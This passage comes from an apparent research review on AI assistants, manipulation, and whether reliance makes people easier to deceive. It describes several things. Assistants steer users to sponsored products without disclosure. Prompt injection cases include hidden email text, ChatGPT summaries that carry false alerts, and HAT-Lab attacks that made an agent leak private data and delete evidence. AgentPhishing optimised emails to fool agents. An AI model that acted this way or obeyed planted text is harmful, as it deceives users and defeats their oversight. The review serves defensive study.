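It is harder to say whether the persuasion hurt anyone. The researchers offered participants $1 in place of their book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant had genuinely convinced participants. Most people may instead not have cared much which book they got, since the books cost $7.40 on average and around two thirds of participants still preferred a dollar. It is probably easier to steer someone between novels they barely want than towards an expensive loan. When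 the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

A smaller study also suggests that people have trouble spotting this kind of selling. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred answers that did not disclose the ads.

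Salvi and colleagues explicitly instructed their assistants to persuade, but a much milder instruction may be enough to make an assistant favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they were booking flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested giving those airlines priority. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

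When models recommended a sponsored flight, they often didn't disclose that it was sponsored. GPT-5.1 failed to do so 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently. Wu and colleagues did not test human customers, so we don't know how many would have noticed the higher price and bought the cheaper ticket.

Users can sometimes undo this steering with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four such requests on similar flight recommendations. The best one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But a request protects only people who think to make it, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not realize anything was wrong.

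### One conversation with no chance to check

All these experiments changed what the assistant did, but none changed how much people had relied on assistants beforehand. The 33-point difference in participants' product decisions in Sabour and colleagues' experiment measures the effect of manipulation among people who were all using an assistant. Years of relying on ChatGPT might have made some of them easier to manipulate, or might have taught them to be careful, but the average result would not show either.

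The experiments also made it hard for participants to check what the assistant told them. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look up the books online. Akbulut and colleagues stopped people from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. Sabour and colleagues' products had no names to search for. These restrictions make the experiments easier to interpret, but they meant that a careful user who normally reads reviews elsewhere had to depend on the assistant's word, much like someone who never checks anything.

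Sabour and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI. People with more trust made slightly more harmful product decisions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), and there was no sign of it in emotional decisions. Trust is also not the same as reliance. In the emotional decisions, people became somewhat more likely to move to a harmful option over the three scenarios, but this was not statistically significant either (p = 0.06). They may have been getting used to the assistant's advice, or getting tired after most of an hour.

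Trust could build over months of conversations, which a single session can't measure. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated shopping with an assistant might make people easier to persuade or more sceptical. Their participants typically spent about 11 minutes on the whole experiment.

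## Do users notice when an attacker has taken over their assistant?

The assistants in those experiments misled people because the researchers had told them to. An outsider usually can't rewrite an assistant's instructions, but can plant something misleading where the assistant will come across it. In the main experiment on these attacks, people usually didn't notice them, although the researchers' method of measuring this leaves the true rate uncertain.

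### A message from a source the user chose

Li and colleagues expect people to be less suspicious of an assistant than of a stranger's email, because someone who asks an assistant to sort an inbox or compare taxi fares is already waiting for the answer and intends to use it.

An assistant can also remove many of the clues that the NIST Phish Scale counts. A summary may leave out the generic greeting, the spelling mistakes and the sender's odd address, so a fraudulent request looks like the genuine ones listed around it.

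Attackers have begun to write emails that target both the user and the assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes emails that the security company Barracuda analysed. One had a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden instructions for the assistant. In another, hidden text told the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. An employee might ignore that email and still make the change after seeing it in the assistant's summary.

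Some attacks leave the user with almost nothing to notice. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent followed the planted instructions and its reply showed nothing suspicious. One attack tried to make a shopping assistant post a one-star review and then tell the user it had posted the five-star review they wanted. The user could discover this only by looking at the review.

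It is simpler for attackers to impersonate a trusted assistant than to take one over. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that attackers set up a chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the genuine ChatGPT website. People took it for an official OpenAI product, and it sent them to a fake security check that tricked them into running a command that could install malware.

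These cases make it plausible that people are less wary of an assistant than of an email, but none of them measures the difference. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure it either, because everyone in it received the false information through an assistant.

### A flaw in ChatGPT's page summaries

*ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published on 29 May 2026, shows that a web page can plant a false alert in ChatGPT's summary of it, much like the one 0DIN put into Gemini's email summaries. Permiso's researchers added instructions to an ordinary web page, opened it in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary, followed by a false notice about a new device on the user's account and a link to click. The notice was in ChatGPT's usual format, and nothing marked it as coming from the page.

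In a second version, the notice contained a QR code instead of a link. Someone who scans the code with a phone goes to an address that never appeared on the computer's screen, which bypasses the browser's checks on suspicious links. A third version loaded an image from the attacker's server as soon as ChatGPT displayed its answer. This revealed the user's IP address to the attacker and confirmed that somebody had asked for a summary of the page.

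Permiso blames the way ChatGPT displayed links and images from a stranger's page as though they were its own. It doesn't blame Firefox, which only passes the page to ChatGPT. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the flaw doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

According to Permiso's timeline, OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from the first report on 29 April. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. The disclosure programme first classified it as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already found the problem.

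Permiso sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such flaws, but it published enough detail for others to check its work. Permiso didn't test the false alert on anybody, so its demonstration doesn't show how many users would believe it.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues tested people on a platform they built called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where participants do office and everyday tasks with the help of an assistant. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Of these, 87% used AI frequently or every day.

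Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The instructions gave them a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate as a hiring manager, and encouraged them to concentrate on the work. They had realistic materials, including CVs and a working email inbox. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the attacks had worked on it 98.9% of the time in earlier trials.

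The researchers interfered at three points: what the assistant reads, what it remembers and what tools it uses.

| Task | Where the interference happened | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Reading: a job advertisement | Used an odd foreign spelling |
| Choose a job candidate | Reading: a CV | Overrated one candidate |
| Write a medical report | Reading: a patient's questionnaire | Reported a falsely high depression score |
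| Assess a candidate's code | Reading: comments in the code | Misjudged the code |
| Answer a question with sources | Reading: a web page | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Suggest software for a project | Memory: stored reference documents | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Memory: details from the first booking | Put private health details in the flight booking |
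| Review and answer emails | Memory: other emails it had seen | Sent private details to a stranger and deleted the evidence |
| Choose transport | Tools: the description of a taxi service | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

Eight of these are attacks by an outsider. In the flight booking, the assistant failed to keep two jobs separate, though nobody had tampered with anything.

The tasks also differed in how easily users could notice the attack. Anyone who read the cover letter closely could see the foreign spelling, and a careful person could check the sum behind the depression score. But the false taxi fare looked like any other fare, and the email assistant hid what it had done. Missing the spelling suggests that someone didn't read carefully, but they may have missed the fare only because they didn't look it up elsewhere.

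Every participant got one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice about possible risks at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside every reply. The rest saw a dialogue box when the assistant produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing. The table shows how often people reported noticing anything unusual.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Others |
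|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of people in the first group confirmed that they had seen the notice, so it did little to warn most of them. The interrupting alert did better, but it still failed three times out of four, even though it appeared at the moment the assistant produced something suspicious. It also depends on software that can identify suspicious output, and a real product with such software could often block the output instead of asking the user about it.

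The alert seemed to work best when people could easily check the assistant's work. It raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for questions with sources, but only from 7.9% to 15% for transport and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues suggest that people who are interrupted still need a quick way to find out what is wrong. This makes sense, but if the people with alerts were spread evenly across the tasks, each rate with the alert comes from about 20 people, so 15% is three people and 40% is eight.

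Warnings also reassured some people. Those who missed the attacks often said afterwards that they trusted AI more, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. One of these people, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Some employees in Lain and colleagues' first phishing trial made a similar mistake when they took a training page as a sign that their company was protecting them.

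### What counts as noticing?

Li and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Someone who was unsure about a clumsy sentence therefore counted as having noticed the attack.

A stricter measure was whether people could correctly describe the attack. According to the paper's introduction, only 2.7% of users could, but this figure seems to be for the group that got the one-time notice. In the group that got the interrupting alert, 17.2% could. This is better evidence that the alert helps than the noticing rate is, because people can't describe an attack correctly just by being generally suspicious. However, the alert itself may have given them a hint.

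Neither measure shows what people did, so the share who noticed nothing is not the same as the share whom the attack deceived. A participant could notice something strange about a job candidate's ranking and still choose that candidate, or choose someone else without suspecting an attack. HAT-Lab recorded people's actions as they worked, but the published results are about their answers afterwards.

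The order of the questions may have affected the answers too. In the published example, the questionnaire asks whether the participant noticed anything, then explains that the assistant's output contained manipulated content. If people answered about their three tasks in order, they knew about one attack before they answered about the second. This would probably have made them report more problems, so it is hard to attribute the low rates to overly subtle questions.

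Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people know when a task is risky and fail to act on it. But the example questionnaire asks for the severity rating only after revealing the attack, so participants may not have thought about the danger at all while they were writing the report.

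#### No group had a clean assistant

Every assistant in the experiment was compromised, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Some people would probably have reported something unusual about a normal assistant, particularly since "unsure" counted. If 5% would have done so, most of the 8.6% who reported something unusual in the experiment could be false alarms.

This matters even more when comparing the warnings. Suppose that with a clean assistant, people would have reported a problem in 2% of tasks after the one-time notice and in 7% with the constant reminder. Then d', which measures how well people tell bad output from good, would be 0.69 with the notice and 0.63 with the reminder. The reminder would have made people more willing to report problems without making them any better at spotting attacks. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody knows the real false alarm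 rates.

#### People or tasks?

The 8.6% that the abstract presents as the share of participants who noticed an attack seems to be a share of tasks, and it applies only to the group with the one-time notice. The results table lists 183 people in that group, and no whole number out of 183 gives 8.6%. But together they did 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other percentages in the table also fit counts of tasks. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

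Li and colleagues also write that they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results table has groups of 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the difference. The overall rate they report, 14.1%, fits only the sizes in the table. They may have added people to one group later or chosen which results to include by a rule they don't describe, and either could make the groups differ in more than their warnings. The gap between the one-time notice and the interrupting alert is too large to be due to chance, but without proper random assignment, the alert may not have caused all of it. The gap between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance alone.

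### Were the experts worse?

Technical professionals noticed attacks less often than others with every kind of warning. When an assistant suggested software for a project, none of the professionals with the one-time notice saw a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They think experts focus on the quality of the assistant's work and assume nobody has interfered with how it was done.

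That may be true, but the evidence is weak. With the one-time notice, the overall gap between professionals and others was 2.8 percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test. By a rough calculation, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five if the two groups were equally observant.

The two groups may also have done different tasks. Li and colleagues write that they assigned the three tasks at random, but also that they gave the medical and programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. If the attacks in those tasks were harder to spot, professionals would do worse overall even if they were just as careful. This can't explain the gap within the software task, but few people did that task.

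People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed the attack significantly less often than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%). Expertise or education is therefore unlikely to give much protection, and an organisation's programmers may not catch attacks that its other staff miss.

The results on trust are harder to interpret. People with less trust in the assistant's output noticed attacks 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for people with more trust. But they reported their trust after the task, and spotting something odd would naturally lower it. Trust in AI before the experiment made almost no difference in that analysis (8.2% against 8.3%). In another comparison, the 85 people who noticed something started with slightly less trust than the other 218, averaging 3.68 out of 5 against 3.96. Frequent AI users noticed less than people who used it rarely or occasionally, but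 that difference could be due to chance.

### When the agent reads the mail alone

The people in HAT-Lab saw what their assistants produced, but an agent that handles email by itself may act on a fraudulent message before its owner sees it. The attacker then deceives the agent rather than the owner, and may not need prompt injection.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested this with ordinary persuasion, using emails that contained no commands telling the agent to abandon its instructions. Agents received an email and could report it, ignore it, reply, click a link or provide information, among other actions. One email was a friendly note from a supposed colleague about moving some data, which asked in passing for an access key. An agent that replied with the key made the same mistake as an employee who gives a password to a stranger.

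The researchers counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or tried to unsubscribe. They counted the agent as complying if it clicked, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. They then combined the results into a susceptibility score:

score = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

D is the share of phishing emails the agent detected, and C is the share it complied with. F₁ also accounts for genuine emails that the agent treated as phishing. Scores range from 0 (safest) to 1 (least safe).

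All six agents detected every phishing email from existing public collections and never complied. Tan and colleagues then had one AI model write new emails and another improve the first model's instructions. After each round, they kept a change only if it made the agent do worse. The improved instructions raised the emails' score against Qwen3.7-Plus from 0.12 to 0.95. Scores against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

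They also wrote one set of instructions meant to work on any agent and tried it on nine others. Four of those nine agents detected fewer than 10% of the resulting emails and complied with more than 45%. A company that tested these agents only on old phishing emails could easily conclude that the agents were safe.

The agents tended to fall for messages that seemed to continue work already in progress. They more easily recognised appeals to urgency and authority, which attackers often use on people. When the researchers replaced the appeal to unfinished work with urgency and authority, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%. The reported percentages fit batches of only 12 phishing emails, which would mean a rise from three detected to all twelve, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

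The benchmark had no human participants. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, without carrying them out, and they could not choose to ask the owner. The results therefore describe an agent working unattended, not one that needs approval before it sends an access key.

For the same reason, an ordinary phishing simulation could give badly misleading results about the owner of such an agent. If the agent deletes the test email, the owner appears careful. If it clicks the link, the software may record a click by the owner, as it does with link scanners. The owner's decision to let the agent act without checking still affects the result, but the owner may have made that decision months before the test.

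When an agent does need its owner's approval, an attack has to get past both the agent and the owner. Suppose a person reading their own mail would act on 10 of every 100 phishing emails. If an agent stops 95 and recommends acting on the other five, the owner might approve all five, which is still half as many losses as without the agent. If the agent stops only 50 and the owner approves 40 of the rest, there are four times as many losses as without it. A test that counts only the owner's approvals would give a failure rate of 100% in the first case and 80% in the second, which makes the safer arrangement look worse.

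## Does relying on an assistant make people easier to deceive?

Someone who approves everything their assistant recommends may still lose less to fraud than someone who reads every email alone, if the assistant stops enough attacks. The effect of reliance therefore depends on how often the assistant is right and what the user does when it is wrong. Researchers have good evidence about both from single sessions, but much less about how months of reliance affect a person's judgement.

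### Reasons to expect harm, and reasons to expect protection

Users may trust an assistant with a good record more than its next answer deserves. If it has summarised 500 emails correctly, its user has little reason to doubt the next summary, and an attacker who corrupts that summary benefits from the trust the earlier ones built. In the laboratory tasks described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people's trust in an AI correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing with it. These correlations were calculated from decisions grouped by level of trust, so trust would predict any single decision less well.

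People who rely on an assistant may also check its answers less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads users of older automated systems to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check a chatbot out of routine, however much they trust it. It also points out that the research it reviews never tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday use.

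People may also get worse at spotting deception themselves. Someone who always asks an assistant whether a message is genuine gets little practice at deciding alone, and will need that practice when a fraudster calls.

But an assistant can also catch scams that its user would miss. Hydari and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory study by Chen and colleagues in which people who relied more on a phishing detection tool were better at avoiding phishing websites. General-purpose assistants are less dependable. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

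Users might also learn an assistant's faults and trust it less. They do this better if someone tells them when it was wrong.

### Trust that starts high and is slow to fall

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this question. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

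The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed their mind.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second repeated this with 128 students but never gave them the answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made the assistant's task harder by making the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant therefore always argued for a wrong answer and deceived every student it persuaded.

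| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Learned the right answers | Did not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure; assistant always right before | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure; assistant half right before | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure; assistant always wrong before | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct; assistant always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct; assistant always wrong before | 21% | 48% |

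People learned to discount a bad assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. Confident students even switched more often with the always-wrong assistant than with the always-right one (48% to 38%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The high figures for unsure students should be discounted somewhat, because Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance, compared with only 3% of confident students.

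The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone learned the right answers. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result doesn't show that people would follow an AI over a doctor or a bank manager.

These results mostly don't show trust growing with use, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Participants in the fourth experiment sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements in their first conversation, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the assistant's influence showed no systematic change over the five conversations, regardless of what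 it had argued.

The danger on this account is that people are slow to correct misplaced trust. They trust the assistant from the start and continue until something proves it wrong, which never happens for much of what they ask. Bad financial advice may take years to show its effects, and a user who loses money may blame the market.

That conclusion is a little too simple, though. In the third experiment, the always-right assistant deceived 67% of the students who had seen it proved right and 38% of those who had not. By a rough calculation, that gap is too large to be due to chance. Seeing the assistant proved right therefore seems to increase trust, although the feedback also showed students that some of their own confident answers were wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer to it. Most of the feedback people get on a good assistant's answers confirms them. For example, the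 train leaves when the assistant said it would, or the recipe works. An assistant with that record may be especially able to mislead its user about something they can't check.

Noticing a problem did not always change what people did. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded 61% of them. They also could not tell that it had been instructed to mislead them, and considered honest error about as likely. A user who mistakes deception for repeated error may correct the assistant's answers but keep using it.

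*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports a small pilot study in which a chatbot gave participants wrong advice about computer security. Obviously bad advice on passwords "shattered" one participant's trust, but others followed advice they doubted.

Jones and colleagues' participants could not look anything up and earned nothing extra for being right. With money at stake, people might check more and lose trust faster. The experiments also varied the assistant's record over five short conversations, but not participants' years of earlier experience with AI.

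### When the AI calls a phishing email safe

An AI's verdict can mislead even security analysts, whose job is to be suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 analysts each classified 25 such emails. A randomly chosen group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not.

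The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. In every analyst's queue, the agent appeared to have judged one phishing email safe and one harmless email malicious. Analysts who saw the false "safe" verdict missed the phishing email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group, which judged the same emails without a verdict. The false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, with error rates of 54% for analysts who saw them and 48% for the control group.

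Analysts apparently investigated emails marked "malicious" more closely and moved on from those marked "safe". They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The 29-point difference is the best available measurement of how relying on an AI affects people's chances of missing a phishing email, because it compares similar people judging the same attempts. Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails, since the agent's group saw the ones marked malicious first and may have relaxed afterwards. Bono had also told this group that 95% of "safe" verdicts were correct, so they had good reason to believe them.

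Correct verdicts seem to have helped. When the agent rightly called an email malicious, analysts missed 12% of them, against 18% in the control group, although this difference could be due to chance. If the agent catches a share r of all phishing emails, the percentage that analysts miss when they see its verdicts is roughly:

12r + 46(1 − r)

The control group missed about 18% of phishing emails. Analysts using the agent would miss the same share if it caught a little over 80% of phishing. In Bono's test it appeared to catch exactly 80%, and the two groups missed nearly the same share. If the agent caught 95%, analysts would miss about 14% and be better off relying on it. But that average applies only if the agent's mistakes are accidental. If an attacker knows how to get a particular email past the agent, analysts will miss that email 46% of the time, however good the agent is on everything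 else.

Bono recommends that the agent close the cases it considers safe without an analyst's review. On emails like Microsoft's, where about 12% were malicious and the agent made no errors, analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. That is a strong argument for a team with more reports than it can read. But if the agent mistakenly clears a phishing email, no analyst will see it.

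People outside security teams have done reasonably well with much weaker help. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged three emails alone and three with a chatbot built on Llama 2, an old, small model. They spotted 94% of phishing emails with the chatbot and 91% without it, and they raised fewer false alarms with it. The chatbot led people to correct a mistake 14 times and to abandon a right answer 3 times, and they ignored its good advice 8 times. They were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite. The numbers are small, and 22 of the 34 people had doctorates, so the study is weak evidence about the public.

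*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared American military cadets with the general public, also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This suggests that people don't simply believe whatever an AI tells them. How the AI gives its advice may matter. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a bare one-line answer from the AI persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

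### Judgement without the assistant

To detect a lasting loss of vigilance, a study has to test people without the assistant. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) calls the relevant outcome "delayed unaided judgment", meaning how well people judge new claims, on topics they have not practised, months later and without help. Existing studies measure parts of this outcome.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of that fall was in spotting fakes,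 and they recognised real news about as well as before. If they had simply become more trusting of everything, they should have accepted more of the real items too.

That is weaker evidence of damage than it looks, because people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Tiredness after the conversations may explain much of the larger fall. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have done after a month of the same sessions without it.

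*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested about 2,200 participants in the United States, India and Singapore, including a control group. The test items were genuine photographs with false captions. One group assessed them with a chatbot that asked questions about the picture, its source and the evidence before giving a verdict. Immediately afterwards, this group was slightly better than the control group at telling true captions from false ones. A week later, working alone, its score had fallen by 0.10 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale (p = 0.09).

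Jaidka and colleagues consider this a real decline. It was clearest in India, where it extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed. But the chatbot group had started about 0.07 points ahead of people who had never used the chatbot, so losing 0.10 would leave the two groups roughly level. Most of the decline may therefore be a short-lived benefit wearing off.

Correcting a particular false belief may have a longer-lasting effect than teaching people to spot new ones. Rani and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

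Arithmetic experiments give firmer evidence that relying on an assistant can hurt people's own performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, while the control group solved 74%. This experiment excluded more weak solvers from the control group, which exaggerated the gap. A second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this and found 71% for the assistant group and 77% for the control group. People who lost the assistant also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the second did not clearly confirm this.

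So a session of 10 to 15 minutes can affect what people do next without help. It is less clear whether they had lost any skill, because the control group had just practised on 11 problems and many of the others had copied the answers. Missed practice matters most to someone still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of such studies, also includes a randomised trial in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. How people use the assistant may also matter. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small, exploratory study of a statistics course, found that students with guided AI use scored higher on unaided quizzes than students with no AI.

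Researchers have studied doctors to see whether people lose a skill they already have when they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the study counted only procedures they did without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

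A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% while using the AI and 36.3% afterwards. The before and after figures did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

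The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial includes a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Polish doctors were also still working in centres that used the AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect the AI's help on some procedures may watch less closely during the rest, and recover once the AI is permanently removed. Neither result applies directly to fraud, because polyps aren't designed to deceive people.

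### Why heavy users can't settle the question

No study appears to have randomly assigned people to rely on an assistant for weeks or months and then measured how easily they are deceived. None seems to have measured whether assistants reduce the money people lose to scams, either. Comparing heavy users with light users would be much quicker, and researchers who study learning often do something similar. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) found that students who relied little on AI did 7% to 8% better in exams than those who relied on it heavily. But students who find a course hard may turn to AI more, which could explain the difference.

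Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how large this kind of error can be. Among people with access to the assistant, those who used it mainly to get answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while the 37 who said they had not used it solved 89%. Comparing these two groups would suggest that using AI lowered scores by 24 percentage points, but the randomized comparison found that having access to it lowered them by 6. The non-users had practised alone, as the control group had, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably better at fractions or more determined, although an easy test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups.

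The same thing could happen with scams. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. If people who dislike it also rely more on assistants, heavy users will fall for more scams even if assistants have no effect on anyone. Researchers could try to adjust for such traits, but they would have to know which ones matter. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that over-reliance and under-reliance on chatbots vary from person to person, but could not identify the causes.

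Selection can also hide harm. Suppose that careless people fall for 20% of scams and careful people for 10%, and that relying on an assistant raises both rates by 4 percentage points. Many careless people lose money after following an assistant's advice and stop relying on it, so that 70% of light users are careless but only 30% of heavy users are. Light users, who no longer rely on an assistant, would fall for 17% of scams. Heavy users would fall for 13% without their assistants and 17% with them. A survey would show no difference between the two groups, even though reliance had made every heavy user easier to deceive.

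## How could a phishing-style test measure the effect of reliance?

If researchers compare heavy users with light users, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the assistants or from the sort of people who use them. A randomised trial could avoid this problem, and simulated phishing already provides most of the components. The trial proposed here, which nobody seems to have run, combines phishing simulations with methods from airport security and from a study of flu vaccination.

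In outline, researchers would choose half of their participants at random and encourage them to use an AI assistant for three months. Afterwards everyone, encouraged or not, would face the same harmless attempts at deception. Each part of a phishing campaign has an equivalent:

| Simulated phishing | Test of assistant users |
|---|---|
| The lure in an email | A planted suggestion, meaning harmless but wrong or self-serving advice from the assistant |
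| Clicking the link | Acting on the suggestion without checking it |
| The report button | A button for flagging an answer as doubtful |
| The landing page | A harmless end point, such as a payment form that sends nothing |
| Untrained employees | People whom nobody encouraged to use an assistant |

The last thing users see must not reveal that they were being tested. A "service unavailable" message would hide this, as the error page did in the trial by Ho and colleagues.

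Recording whether someone acted without checking is harder than recording whether they clicked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden flaws were often highly confident, and some had run checks too general to reveal them. People who check badly can be deceived too, but only never checking counts as reliance, so the software should record both whether people opened the original source and what they did next.

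### What the trial would measure

The trial is meant to measure how much three months of reliance changes a person's chance of being deceived by a given attempt. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without that reliance, so the trial compares the averages of two randomly chosen groups.

In any test that involves an assistant, both groups would use the same assistant for the same tasks, so that an attack hidden in white text could reach everyone.

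The test would measure a change in people's judgement. Estimating their total losses to fraud would require a separate count of the scams that the assistant blocks.

### Encouraging people instead of instructing them

The simplest trial would require one group to use an assistant and forbid the other from using one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar trial in which it paid software developers $50 an hour and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its data were an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work. A phishing-style trial that banned assistants would probably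 lose the people who rely on them most.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) explains an alternative, using a study of flu vaccination by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney. They sent letters to randomly chosen doctors encouraging them to vaccinate their patients, but didn't decide which patients got the vaccine. They then compared flu-related hospital visits among the patients of doctors who had and hadn't received a letter. Statisticians call this an encouragement design, and it works because the letters are assigned at random.

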